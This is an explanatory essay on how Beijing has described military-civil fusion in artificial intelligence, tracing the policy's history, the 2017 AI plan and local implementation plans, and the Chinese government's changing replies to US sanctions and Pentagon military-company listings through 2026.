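# How Beijing has described military-civil fusion in AI, and why it now says less about it

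## What is military-civil fusion, and what was Xi Jinping's 2017 commission for?

Military-civil fusion (军民融合, *junmin ronghe*) is a Chinese policy of sharing technology, people, facilities and money between the civilian economy and the country's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The sharing runs both ways, at least in principle. The carmaker Changan began as part of the defense industry, according to Stone's *Military-Civil Fusion Terminology* (2021), a glossary for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. In the other direction, Elsa Kania writes in *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* (The Strategy Bridge, 2019) that some large e-commerce companies have provided the PLA Air Force with drones for logistics.

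Military-civil fusion responds to a budget problem. Chinese strategists concluded from the 1991 Gulf War that technology decides modern wars, but each generation of weapons cost far more than the last. Party leaders were reluctant to let defense spending grow faster than the economy, partly because many in China believed that military overspending had helped bring down the Soviet Union. Lafferty, in *Civil-Military Integration and PLA Reforms*, a chapter for the US National Defense University, describes fusion as a way to make one investment serve both sides by joining military and civilian laboratories, suppliers and training systems. The argument for fusion depends on how much technology has both civilian and military uses. Chinese analysts regularly claim that the share is over 80 percent for the equipment of leading military powers, though the figure is probably better evidence of how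 they argue for fusion than of the actual share.

### From combination to fusion

The Communist Party pursued versions of this idea before it took power. In 1942 Mao Zedong wanted to balance the army's needs with the people's, so that taxation would not ruin the areas that fed the troops. In 1957 a government ministry made 军民结合 (*junmin jiehe*) part of its guidelines for the defense industry. English writers usually translate this older term as "civil-military integration".

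The idea rose to prominence under Deng Xiaoping in the 1980s, when it mostly meant using military capacity for civilian purposes. Deng wanted defense factories to devote at least half their capacity to civilian goods, and by Stone's account the industry built 475 civilian production lines in that decade at a cost of more than 3 billion yuan. Jiang Zemin, who led the Party in the 1990s, still put economic growth first but began to shift the emphasis back toward the military, with a richer and more advanced civilian economy meant to become a source of military strength.

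In a report to the 2007 Party Congress, Hu Jintao called for a path of military-civilian fusion "with Chinese characteristics". Audrey Fritz's *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, identifies this as the first authoritative use of the term as a guiding principle. Hu had replaced *jiehe* ("combination") with *ronghe* ("fusion"). Chinese strategists often explain the difference by comparing *jiehe* to a mechanical joining, in which the forces of two parts add up, and *ronghe* to a chemical reaction. Xiang Qiao, an executive at China's state aircraft-engine maker, has written that the force released by fusion can be "infinitely great".

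Civil-military integration mainly concerned the defense industry and what its factories should make. Military-civil fusion is far broader, as described by Jiang Luming, a prominent Chinese theorist of the policy. On the military side, Jiang includes technology, industry, facilities, education and mobilization for war. The civilian side covers the national systems for science, talent, social services and emergency management, along with new fields such as space, cyberspace and artificial intelligence. Still, it would be a mistake to read too much into any one word. Stone points out that these slogans rarely have official definitions, and that even authoritative Chinese writers sometimes confuse similar ones.

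Fritz counted four uses of the term "military-civil fusion" in the Five-Year Plan for 2011–2015 and ten in the plan for 2016–2020. In March 2015 Xi Jinping told PLA delegates to the national legislature that fusion would become a national strategy. The Politburo, the Party's leading body of about two dozen members, ratified the decision a year later. This delay is probably why China Daily's short explainer for English readers, *军民融合发展 (jūnmín rónghé fāzhǎn)* (2017), dates the new status to the beginning of 2016. Xi also announced that China was moving from "initial" to "deep" fusion, and asked for more work at sea, in space and in cyberspace.

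### One phrase, several English names

The policy has at least four names in English. State media announced the 2017 commission as a body for "integrated military and civilian development". Five months later, China Daily's *Xi: Integrate military and civil sectors* (2017) called the same policy "civil-military integration". By 2018 the usual official wording was "military-civilian integration", which appears beside the Chinese 军民融合 in a bilingual text from the state news agency Xinhua, *习近平:加快推动军民融合深度发展* (2018). The US government and many analysts say "military-civil fusion", but Lafferty, writing for an American military university, translates *ronghe* as "civil-military integration" throughout.

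Official translators often use one English phrase for both *jiehe* and *ronghe*, as Kania observes, so people who read only the English cannot see that Hu and Xi replaced one policy term with another. Chinese officials distinguish the two terms when they write for each other. For example, the science and technology plan that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published as *The 13th Five-Year Special Plan for S&T Military-Civil Fusion Development* uses the older term, *jiehe*, for work in 2011–2015 and the newer one, *ronghe*, in its title.

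The English names also leave different impressions. "Integrated development" sounds like economic planning. "Civil-military integration" sounds like American procurement reform, and a US congressional research office did use the phrase in the title of a 1994 report that Chinese specialists still cite. "Fusion" suggests that companies and the military are no longer separate.

"Fusion" is the literal translation rather than a hostile one. It fits the chemical metaphor that Chinese strategists chose, and Kania reports that Chinese scholars now accept it. The official version also has a basis in the Chinese, because the commission's name includes the word for "development" (发展), which the American phrase drops. But "fusion" names a goal, and readers can easily mistake it for an accomplished fact. Kania found this mistake in some American discussion in 2019, when a deeper merging of the two sectors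 still seemed largely an aspiration.

The milder wording can also mislead. China Daily told its English-language readers in June 2017 that civil-military integration generally refers to the defense industry passing technology to civilian firms. That is a fair description of Deng's policy, but it leaves out the half of Xi's policy in which civilian technology goes to the military. The same article reports that Xi had told military delegates in March to use the country's scientific achievements to modernize the PLA's weapons.

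### Why Xi wanted a commission

Chinese officials and scholars had been complaining about the policy's execution for years by the time Xi raised its rank. According to Lafferty, the underlying problem was that nobody was in charge. In 2010, guidelines from the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission (which commands the PLA) spread responsibility across at least 20 institutions. The highest government office working only on the policy was a department of the industry ministry, whose name still contained the old word *jiehe*. It could pass on information and make introductions, but the laboratories and factories belonged to agencies that outranked it. From 2012, the ministry also led a coordinating group of 23 military and civilian departments. Its members met every year to describe their work, but none could settle a dispute because they all held the same rank.

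Barriers between the military and civilian sectors remained, however. Defense institutions had long had their own resources, management and technical standards, separate from the rest of the country. Military and civilian institutes each paid for the same research. State-owned contractors dominated weapons work and had little reason to welcome private competitors. Procurement was so closed that the PLA had no authorized website for its purchasing notices until January 2015. The PLA then put more than 1,000 projects out to competitive bidding in 2016 and again in 2017, so procurement was already starting to open before Xi's commission met.

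Local officials were another obstacle. Many waited for instructions from above, or treated the policy as Beijing's business and looked after local interests. Chinese analysts tended to blame poor understanding and recommend more education from the top. Lafferty thinks the incentives were wrong, which seems the better explanation, because a provincial official or the head of a state arms firm could understand fusion well and still lose from it.

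Xi responded by putting the policy under leaders whom nobody could outrank. On January 22, 2017, the Politburo decided to set up the Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development (the Commission), with Xi at its head. According to Xinhua's *Xi to head central commission for integrated military, civilian development* (2017), its job was "decision-making, deliberation and coordination" on major issues in the field. The Commission reports to the Politburo and its Standing Committee, the Party's few top leaders. As a Party body, it can direct both ministries and the military, which the industry ministry never could.

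The Commission first met on June 20, 2017. Xi presided as chairman, and three other Standing Committee members, Premier Li Keqiang, Liu Yunshan and Zhang Gaoli, served as vice-chairmen. State television footage showed six more Politburo members, including both vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission, according to CCAS's *Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development*, a note from an Indian research center on China. Zhang, the vice premier who oversaw the economy, took charge of the Commission's office and its daily work, a job that normally goes to someone more junior.

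Xinhua's *Xi urges efforts to boost integrated military and civilian development* (2017) reported that those present adopted working rules, a list of immediate tasks and a guideline for setting up local counterparts. Xi identified areas with room for progress, which CGTN (2017), the state broadcaster's international channel, listed as infrastructure, the defense technology industry, weapons procurement, training, civilian support services for the military and mobilization. He also promised to break the hold of vested interests and remove obstacles for private companies in defense work.

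State media reported at least three more full meetings:

- On September 22, 2017 the members approved a plan for the defense science and technology industry, as Xinhua's *Xi stresses integrated military, civilian development* (2017) reported.
- On March 2, 2018 Xi linked fusion to a broader aim from the previous autumn's Party Congress, an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", in the English of Xinhua's *Xi stresses military-civilian integration in new era* (2018). The members also called for faster reform of arms purchasing, the pricing of military supplies and uneven taxation.
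- On October 15, 2018 they passed a guideline on legislation for the policy and called for more competitive procurement. Xinhua's *President Xi urges deeper military-civilian integration* (2018) numbered this the "second session", apparently because the count had started again after the 2017 Party Congress.

Between these meetings, on July 31, apparently also in 2018, the Commission's office joined the national standards agency and two defense procurement and industry bodies in adopting a plan to bring military and civilian standards together, according to a CCAS summary of a Xinhua report.

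Every province set up its own military-civil fusion commission, with an office to carry out the commission's orders. In *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, an article in The Diplomat, Martinson (2026) found some of these offices still operating years after the term had faded from national documents.

The record up to 2018 suggests that military-civil fusion had not yet happened, even with a commission under Xi. Xi took personal control because lower-ranking bodies had failed to get ministries, generals and state firms to cooperate. The commission meant that someone could now give orders about the old management problems, but Lafferty judged that none of them had gone away. A later article in War on the Rocks, a defense commentary site, still describes procurement reform and military-civil fusion as limited by "entrenched problems in the party-state system".

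### Which Chinese documents carry authority

Outsiders know this policy largely through what Beijing publishes. China specialists give most weight to documents that directly express the will of the Party or the government, which they call "authoritative". Martinson ranks the Communist Party's Charter highest among these, and also includes Xi's own words, white papers (official policy statements, such as those on national defense), the government's annual work report to the legislature and the outlines of Five-Year Plans. A book by a PLA scholar like Jiang Luming may explain fusion more fully, but it does not commit the leadership to anything.

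A Five-Year Plan outline is the public document that sets China's national policy for five years. The 13th covers 2016–2020, the 14th 2021–2025 and the 15th 2026–2030. Provinces publish their own outlines, and ministries draw up specialized plans for particular fields but don't release all of them. Each national outline covers much the same topics as the last, so analysts often compare them and draw conclusions from what was added or removed.

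Officials handled all of this material before it became public. The reports of the Commission's meetings, for instance, are news agency summaries, and Martinson warns that outsiders cannot know what editors removed from such summaries.

Beijing showed little reticence about military-civil fusion in 2016. The outline of the 13th Five-Year Plan, issued that March, has a subsection on it and names the sea, space and cyberspace as priority fields. Two plans added artificial intelligence to these priorities in 2017: the specialized plan for science and technology, and a national AI plan issued in July.

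## What did the 2017 AI plan say about the military?

China's State Council finished the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 AI plan) on July 8, 2017, less than three weeks after the Commission's first meeting, and released it on July 20. Its main goal is for China to become the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. Most of its six main tasks concern research, industry and public services. The fourth is to strengthen military-civil fusion in AI, which the plan covers in one five-sentence paragraph.

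Four specialists on Chinese technology policy, including Elsa Kania, published an English version of the plan, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), within two weeks of its release. The translation uses three slightly different English names for the policy and leaves some phrases obscure, but the Chinese text in the State Council's gazette makes these clear.

### The five sentences on fusion

The first sentence ties AI to the national fusion strategy. It calls for "all-element, multi-field, high efficiency" fusion, a phrase that also appears elsewhere in the plan, and assigns no specific tasks to anyone.

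The second sentence says that research institutes, universities, companies and defense-industry units should set up regular channels for communication and coordination. The list does not include the PLA or name any individual company. The same sentence also calls on planners to organize research on AI's basic theory and general-purpose techniques around shared military and civilian use. The English translation omits this point, which matters because it means that military needs should count when officials plan basic research, well before there are any products to adapt.

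Under the third sentence, technology should move in both directions. AI should strongly support command decisions, war-gaming and defense equipment, and officials should guide AI developed for defense into civilian use. The translators wrote "military deduction" for war-gaming. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, takes the Chinese phrase to cover planning, analysis and simulation as well. The list of military uses is open-ended, since it ends with "etc." It does not specify any weapon, or how much a commander should leave to a machine.

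The fourth sentence is only about helping the military. It encourages strong civilian research teams to join major defense AI projects and calls for AI technologies of all kinds to enter defense innovation quickly. In the whole paragraph, three clauses are about moving civilian AI into the armed forces, and one is about moving defense AI into civilian use. A month earlier, China Daily's explanation for foreign readers had instead emphasized the move from military to civilian use.

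In the last sentence, the State Council called for common technical standards for military and civilian AI, along with coordinated planning and open sharing of research platforms and bases. An earlier part of the plan lists such platforms, including supercomputing centers, public data sets, open-source software and test environments for unmanned vehicles. All of them are to promote sharing between military and civilian users.

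### A small part of a large plan

The paragraph on military-civil fusion takes up about 280 of the plan's roughly 20,000 Chinese characters, or a little over 1 percent. The State Council set numerical targets for the economy: a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. It set no numerical targets for defense. The plan gives far more detail on farms, courts, hospitals and transport than on the military, and even covers digital companions for the elderly.

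*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) contains three readings of the plan, published with its translation. In the first, Rogier Creemers compares the plan to a child's list for Santa. He writes that the military, which foreign observers had stressed, was "only one goal among others", such as containing the cost of health care in an aging country. He also thinks the drafters included some phrases merely to keep parts of the bureaucracy happy.

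A character count understates the military's place in the plan, though. The plan's guiding principle is to speed up the "deep integration" of AI with the economy, society and national defense. It also lists defense among the fields where AI should be widely used by 2025 and among the needs that new digital infrastructure should meet. Much of the research agenda would be useful to an army even where the plan does not mention one. Kania (2017) pointed to swarm intelligence and autonomous unmanned systems in *The Dual-Use Dilemma in China's New AI Plan*, an article published the week after the plan's release.

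Kania noted in a paper for Brookings (2020) that, nearly three years after the 2017 plan, the Central Military Commission had still not released its own AI strategy.

### Whom the plan binds

The 2017 AI plan is a government policy, not a law. The cover notice to the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) instructs provincial governments, ministries and institutions under the council's direct control to carry it out. The science ministry was given the day-to-day work of implementing the plan and a new office to do it, under a leading group on science and technology reform. The plan mentions neither the Commission nor the Central Military Commission. The State Council does not command the armed forces, so it could ask for AI that supports the PLA but could not order the PLA to use it.

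The plan is not addressed to private companies either. It mostly describes them as firms to attract with tax breaks, public funds and a promise that they would choose their own technical routes. The verbs in the paragraph on military-civil fusion are "encourage", "guide" and "promote".

The line on platforms comes closest to an obligation, because its Chinese verb (要) can mean "should" or "must". The State Council also wanted large internet companies to build cloud platforms, so the line could conceivably cover a private operator. But the line sets no penalty or deadline and leaves the details to other rules. The plan itself does not require private companies to share technology with the military, though American officials have since argued that Chinese law does. Companies may still find the State Council's encouragement hard to ignore, especially if they want public money.

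### How Kania read the plan in 2017

Kania thought the plan made fusion in AI explicit, and she was particularly concerned about its implications for foreigners. The State Council also encouraged Chinese AI companies to buy firms and open laboratories abroad, and invited foreign companies to do research in China, so technology from a purely commercial venture could end up supporting the PLA. She wanted American institutions to take this into account when dealing with China, but warned that a badly aimed response could drive investment away from American start-ups.

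Her November report gives examples of cooperation already under way. iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, had held a license to do business with the PLA since 2014. The PLA's former armaments department had used video surveillance technology from Hikvision, which belongs to a state-owned defense group, to record and analyze training exercises. Tsinghua University had announced plans for a fusion laboratory whose work would include AI. Since the iFlytek and Hikvision cases began before the plan, they suggest the State Council was endorsing an existing practice more than starting a new one.

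Kania expected Xi's Commission to direct the work, but thought that "considerable obstacles" might remain. Besides the old procurement barriers, some private firms might not want the PLA's business. AI also brought technical problems. She thought translation software was probably already helping Chinese intelligence and self-driving systems could go into military vehicles fairly easily, but other algorithms would need retraining on military data, which the PLA might struggle to collect and share. It was too early in 2017 to know whether the new institutions could overcome these obstacles.

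### How Tianjin turned the wording into projects

Tianjin, a port city near Beijing with the rank of a province, wrote its own action plan in 2018 for military-civil fusion in "intelligent technologies". City officials listed the 2017 AI plan first among the documents they were carrying out. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which has published a detailed summary of Tianjin's plan, considers it among the most detailed of many local ones.

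Tianjin wanted to have a joint innovation platform by 2020 for six defense industries: aerospace, aviation, nuclear, shipbuilding, weapons and military electronics. Some targets are exact, such as a supercomputer processor with at least 256 cores, or 40 technical upgrades in rocket manufacturing. The goal for 2025, a "deep development situation" for fusion, would be hard to check.

Where the State Council had written only of universities and defense-industry units, Tianjin named them:

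- The PLA's Academy of Military Sciences would work with the city on advanced AI, intelligent operating systems and drones.
- Two other military institutions, the National University of Defense Technology and the PLA Information Engineering University, would cooperate with research centers in the city's Binhai district.
- Tianjin Aerospace Long March Rocket Manufacturing, a state-owned company, would improve its machining, welding and testing.
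- The Binhai institutes of Peking University and Zhejiang University would supply researchers and students.

Tianjin also planned for two-way transfer between the military and civilian sectors. It would open defense laboratories to private companies "in an orderly way" and let local companies bid for PLA contracts through a new platform. The science ministry and the Central Military Commission's science and technology committee would guide that platform. Officials wanted research on brain-computer interfaces to produce both wheelchairs for disabled people and automatic sniper rifles that a soldier could control by thought.

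Much of the plan has little to do with AI. It covers rocket welding, isotope separation and robots that strip rust from ships' hulls. Tianjin already had rocket, satellite and processor makers, and its officials seem to have used a national call for AI projects partly to seek support for existing industries.

The plan is vague about financing. Tianjin would seek central subsidies, draw on its Haihe Industry Fund, encourage banks to offer suitable products and let qualified companies issue bonds, but CSET's summary gives no amounts for any of these sources. Because the plan names them, CSET's claim that it does not explain how Tianjin would pay for its objectives is slightly too strong. Tianjin had set aside 20 billion yuan ($2.9 billion) for the Haihe fund in 2017 and hoped to attract another 500 billion yuan from outside investors. The fund was for advanced manufacturing in general, so neither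 figure measures spending on military-civil fusion.

For companies, the city's plan offered contracts, credit and access to laboratories. CSET's summary mentions no requirement that they take part.

### What two ministries did with it

The Ministry of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* (2018) also implements the 2017 AI plan. Support for military-civil fusion is one of its four basic principles and one of its 18 tasks. Under that task, universities should build joint military-civilian AI bases and take on more joint projects. The ministry singled out finding and understanding information, unmanned systems, and systems that combine people and machines. It wanted innovations to be "upgraded for military use and downgraded for civilian use", a slogan that ranks the military version higher. The ministry also wanted 50 AI schools or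 research centers and 100 combined degree subjects by 2020 but, like the State Council in its plan, set no figure for military projects.

DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the industry ministry's three-year AI plan from December 2017 contains nothing about fusion or the armed forces, although the plan covers drones, facial recognition and advanced chips. The ministry had coordinated fusion before the Commission existed. Beijing was promoting fusion loudly at the time, so the omission can hardly have been meant to hide it. The plan was about commercial products and manufacturing, and the ministry probably saw no need to mention the military. The absence of the term from an AI document is therefore weak evidence of concealment on its own.

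### The "AI Plus" policy of 2025

In August 2025 the State Council issued a new national AI policy, its opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative, which focuses on getting AI into use. The policy sets adoption targets for new smart devices and AI agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Its six priority areas are science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and global cooperation.

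The Chinese text of the opinions does not contain the term for military-civil fusion (军民融合), the older term 军民结合 or the word for national defense (国防). The character for "army" (军) occurs only inside an ordinary word for "leading" (领军), as in leading talent. The text uses no substitute term either, including the broader phrase that Xi linked to fusion in 2018, the "integrated national strategic system and capabilities". The closest reference is the State Council's call to get better at using AI to "safeguard and shape" national security, which appears in a passage on workplace safety, disaster relief and policing. It proposes no exchange between companies and the military.

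The opening of the 2025 opinions leaves out national defense, which is more revealing than the missing term. In 2017 the State Council wanted AI deeply integrated with the economy, society and national defense. The 2025 opinions use almost the same phrase, but mention only every industry and field of the economy and society.

This is consistent with Beijing having become more careful about mentioning the military in public AI policy, but does not prove it. A policy on adoption has less reason to discuss defense than a plan for the whole field, and one document is a small sample of Beijing's recent AI policy. The State Council also did not withdraw the earlier plan, whose goals run to 2030. A copy printed from the government's website in November 2025 still has all five sentences on fusion.

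## How has Beijing answered American accusations?

In 2019, American officials began describing military-civil fusion as compulsory. That October, Vice President Mike Pence said that "by law and presidential fiat" companies in China, including foreign ones, must share their technologies with the Chinese military. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo told a Silicon Valley audience in January 2020 that Chinese companies and researchers must do so "under penalty of law". Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai quote and dispute both claims in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a policy brief for the Center for a New American Security.

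In March 2020, a senior U.S. official set out the case at more length in a press briefing, which the State Department published as *The PRC's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2020). The official said China was acquiring foreign technology, particularly for AI, through theft, deceptive research partnerships and civilian trade, and then diverting it to the PLA. When a reporter asked for a concrete example, the official named a Chinese nuclear power company that had taken over a small-reactor project from the military and was looking for foreign partners. The example raises a real concern about who benefits from such partnerships, but it does not show a private company being forced to give the PLA anything.

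### From speeches to sanctions

In May 2020 President Trump issued a proclamation denying visas to Chinese students and researchers from universities involved in military-civil fusion, which it defined as actions "to acquire and divert foreign technologies". Kania and Laskai object that this definition describes technology transfer in general and has little to do with the core of the Chinese policy. In November Trump barred Americans from investing in companies that Washington said the Chinese military owned or controlled.

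President Biden revised the investment ban in June 2021, and the Pentagon published a new list of Chinese military companies the same day, as CSET's *The Strategic and Legal Implications of Biden's New China Sanctions* recounts. Congress had required the list in Section 1260H of a 2021 defense law. It covers companies that the Chinese military owns or controls and also "military-civil fusion contributors" to China's defense industry, so a Chinese policy slogan became a category in American law. When the Pentagon updated the list in early 2024, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Releases List of People's Republic of China (PRC) Military Companies* (2024) presented the update as part of "highlighting and countering" the Chinese policy.

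The 2021 law set no immediate penalty for companies on the list, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The Pentagon may no longer sign contracts with listed companies, and a wider ban on buying their products through third parties takes effect in 2027. The list grew from 134 companies in January 2025 to 188 after an update on June 8, 2026, which added Alibaba, Baidu, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree.

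### How the replies changed

At a Chinese Foreign Ministry press conference on November 13, 2020, Bloomberg asked about Trump's investment ban. According to the ministry's English transcript, spokesman Wang Wenbin replied that the United States, "out of political motives", was stigmatizing "China's policy of military-civilian integration". He urged Washington to view the policy correctly, but did not explain what a correct view would be.

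Hua Chunying, another spokesperson, gave a much fuller defense at the ministry's press conference on December 3, 2020. The question came from the Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper, so the ministry was probably glad to take it. Hua called integrated military and civilian development "a customary international practice" that the United States had followed since before the First World War. She said the American multinational Lockheed Martin, for example, was itself a product of "military-civil fusion" and made both military and civilian goods. She accused Washington of forbidding others to do what it did itself, and of wanting an excuse to cut China off from high technology.

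She repeated most of this at the press conference on January 5, 2021, again defending China's policy by name. In English, official translators called the Chinese policy "integration" and used "fusion" only for the American one.

The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) objected in early 2021 after the Pentagon added Xiaomi, the state aircraft maker COMAC and seven others to an older list of military companies. It argued that these were well-known brands in home electronics, appliances and civil aircraft, and that Washington had ignored fair procedure, but it did not discuss military-civil fusion. That June, Wang answered Biden's investment order by accusing the United States of "generalizing the concept of national security", as Xinhua's *China condemns US for blacklisting Chinese firms* (2021) reported.

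By 2024 the Foreign Ministry's argument had shifted. At its press conference on February 1, Bloomberg asked about the listing of the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory and the AI company Megvii. Wang complained that the United States was "overstretching the concept of national security". He called the US government "the mastermind of military-civil fusion policy" without mentioning that China has such a policy too. The history had also become garbled in the English transcript, which dates the American policy from before the First World War, "when the US Pentagon set up offices in the Silicon Valley". Neither the Pentagon nor Silicon Valley existed then, and the translator may have run two points together.

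In January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent and the battery maker CATL to its list of Chinese military companies. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun again objected to "overstretching" and defended the Chinese people's right to development, Dewey Sim reported in the South China Morning Post article *US 'going after Chinese companies'*. The remarks Sim quotes do not mention military-civil fusion, even as an American practice.

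Lin Jian also did not mention military-civil fusion when Agence France-Presse asked about Alibaba and other technology companies at the press conference on June 9, 2026. In a three-sentence answer, he opposed the "overstretching" of national security and the "discriminatory lists", urged Washington to correct its wrongdoings, and promised to protect Chinese businesses.

Lin's complaint about national security repeated one Hua had made in January 2021, but without her defense of fusion. Hua's answer of January 5, 2021 is the latest of these replies to defend China's own policy by name, and by February 2024 Wang was attributing fusion only to the United States. The change is hard to date precisely because the ministry takes questions on most working days, and someone may have defended the policy in between.

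Differences in the questions do not seem to explain the change. Bloomberg's questions in November 2020, January 2021 and February 2024 mentioned only companies and the military, but the spokesperson brought up fusion each time. Lin received a similar question in 2026 and did not mention fusion. The term was also disappearing from China's leading domestic documents during these years.

### The countermeasures of June 2026

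While saying less about fusion, Beijing has also threatened to retaliate. On June 13, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of disregarding the consensus that Trump and Xi had reached at their meeting in Beijing the month before. It demanded that the United States withdraw the new listings and threatened "resolute and effective countermeasures".

On June 22, MOFCOM barred exporters from supplying ten American entities with dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its statement named only one of the entities, Aveox, and cited China's export control law and the expansion of the Pentagon's list. The same day, the Finance Ministry excluded products made by 46 American companies from Chinese government procurement. Three days later, MOFCOM (2026) explained both measures by saying that China had "no choice" and that all the American companies were "military-related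 enterprises".

The procurement ban resembles the American measure it answers, because both governments now refuse to buy from companies that they associate with the other's armed forces. The export ban also weakens the complaint about "overstretching", because Beijing evidently accepts that a government may restrict trade in civilian technology that an army could use. At the June 9 press conference where he criticized the Pentagon's list, Lin defended a ban on dual-use exports to Japan's military and to any other user that could strengthen it. Beijing can still argue that Washington applies the principle too widely, but whether it does depends on the facts about each company.

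### Is fusion a normal international practice?

Hua's comparison with the United States has considerable support. Kania and Laskai credit the integrated circuit, GPS, the internet and stealth technology to cooperation between the US government and private industry. They also found that Chinese specialists already applied the term 军民融合 to the American system and regarded it as the most fused in the world. The Chinese military has copied parts of that system. It has held technology contests in the style of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and set up a "rapid-response small group" in Shenzhen to bring in commercial technology, much as the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit does.

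Lockheed Martin was a poor example, though, because it is mainly a defense contractor. The dispute over fusion is about companies like Alibaba, whose main business is civilian. American universities and technology companies with defense research contracts would have been a closer comparison.

In March 2020, nine months before Hua spoke, a State Department official had conceded to reporters that many countries, including the United States, use civilian and academic talent to modernize their armed forces. The official objected that China diverted foreign dual-use technology to its military, often without its partners' knowledge, despite international norms against doing so. Hua did not respond to that objection. The charge is serious if true, but it is mostly one of deception, and a country could deceive its research partners without any policy of fusion. Kania and Laskai likewise treat illicit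 technology transfer as a separate problem that needs its own remedies.

Another difference is that an American company can more readily resist a government demand by going to court or to the press. Kania and Laskai consider the rule of law and public accountability the most important part of the American model, and the part that China cannot copy under its current system. If they are right, the two countries can want the same thing from their technology companies and still treat them very differently. Hua's charge of double standards therefore answers American politicians who condemn fusion as such, but not those who object to coercion or diversion.

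### Does Chinese law force companies to share?

Pence and Pompeo appear to have been wrong about the law, since Kania and Laskai found no statute that requires companies to take part in military-civil fusion. The investor Peter Thiel had claimed that a constitutional amendment required all research in China to be shared with the PLA. Kania and Laskai think he confused China's constitution with the Communist Party's, which binds only Party members. In 2017 the Party added fusion to a list of strategies in its constitution, alongside rural revitalization and sustainable development.

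China's legislature put a law to promote fusion on its agenda as early as March 2012. It had a draft by the fall of 2018 but made little progress over the next two years. Chinese experts often complained that the policy lacked a proper legal basis, which suggests that the law did not yet compel everyone to take part.

Other laws are vaguer. When a reporter asked about Huawei in March 2020, the State Department official cited China's national security and national intelligence laws, which the official said compel any Chinese person or entity to cooperate with the security and intelligence services. That is worrying for anyone who gives Huawei their data, but it is different from a duty to share technology with the PLA. The National Security Law of 2015 obliges companies to safeguard national security, and a 1997 defense law provides for action against anyone who refuses "national defense obligations".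 Kania and Laskai think officials could stretch such provisions to cover military technology, but doubt the provisions would work well for that purpose.

The lack of a specific law offers only limited reassurance, because the same paper acknowledges that the Chinese government could make a company hand over a particular technology without one. The paper considers it unlikely that the government does this routinely, since a modern weapon can have thousands of suppliers and officials cannot coerce them all into working well together. Companies also resist official demands. The ride-hailing firm Didi once answered a regulator's request for user data with paper printouts, and Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring program.

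Participation was also low. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only 2 percent of private high-tech companies did defense work, mostly in auxiliary roles, up from less than 1 percent in 2010. These low figures are evidence against the idea that Beijing was enforcing a general legal duty. But they are old, and Xi was already tightening Party control over companies when Kania and Laskai wrote, so participation in 2026 could be considerably higher.

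In their answers of November 2020, December 2020 and January 2021, Wang and Hua never denied that Chinese law compels companies to share technology, although American analysts would soon publish a detailed case that it doesn't. Perhaps they did not want to say publicly that a Chinese company is allowed to refuse its government.

### Political motives and accurate listings

Wang's charge of "political motives" is difficult to prove or disprove. American politicians used fusion to justify a broad range of policies, from banning Huawei's equipment to separating the two economies, and Kania and Laskai thought some of them had come to suspect all Chinese companies. But political motives would not show that a company was wrongly listed, since it might still do work for the PLA, and officials without such motives can also make mistakes.

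The companies mostly dispute the facts. In June 2026 Baidu called the suggestion that it is a military company "entirely baseless", and Alibaba said it was neither a military company "nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy" (Zhang, *US slammed for putting Chinese firms on blacklist*, China Daily, 2026). The state newspaper thus printed the term "military-civil fusion" in Alibaba's denial, although Lin's statement in the same article avoids it. BYD also said there was no basis for its listing (Associated Press, *China opposes US move to list top firms as military companies*, 2026).

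Alibaba sued later that month. The Pentagon says it listed the company because of its affiliations with two government bodies, one that supervises state-owned assets and the industry ministry, which regulates technology companies. Tang (2026) reported in *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* that Alibaba denies any relationship with the first and says every company operating in China, including American ones, must comply with the second. "A regulator is not an affiliate," Alibaba argues in its petition. Alibaba seems to be right on that point, since otherwise the Pentagon could list almost any technology company in China.

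Alibaba's broader denial is less convincing. In 2021 Kania and Laskai wrote that its cloud business had apparently supported data centers for promoting military-civil fusion, and that one of its vice presidents had attended a military conference on big data. Alibaba also told the court that it has no military license. But in 2021 companies with foreign investors could not get the licenses needed to participate fully, and some military work did not require one. The evidence about Baidu was more specific. Baidu had helped organize a contest in machine reading for military intelligence, and it had a joint laboratory with a state defense electronics group that reportedly worked on AI for command and control. None of this shows how much either company was doing for the PLA in 2026.

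American judges have found fault with several listings since then:

- On August 7, 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the Pentagon from enforcing its listing of WuXi AppTec, a pharmaceutical services company. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the judge found all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient.
- On August 14 an appeals court told a lower court to reconsider the case of the drone maker DJI. Judge Garcia (2026) wrote the opinion. The court rejected most of DJI's arguments but found no public rationale for the claim that it contributes to China's defense industry, as AsiaOne's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* (2026) reported. The lower court may still uphold the listing on classified evidence.
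- On August 18 the same appeals court ruled for Hesai, which makes laser sensors, in another opinion by Garcia. The Pentagon had given Hesai no notice, no access to its unclassified evidence and no meaningful chance to respond, according to the Chinese news site Guancha. The court left the listing in place while the Pentagon reconsiders it.

The WuXi AppTec ruling supports Beijing's complaint that the United States lists companies without good grounds. The other two rulings are more limited, because Hesai won on procedure and the DJI ruling leaves open whether secret evidence would justify the listing. None of the three depended on whether military-civil fusion is a legitimate policy or on why Washington objects to it.

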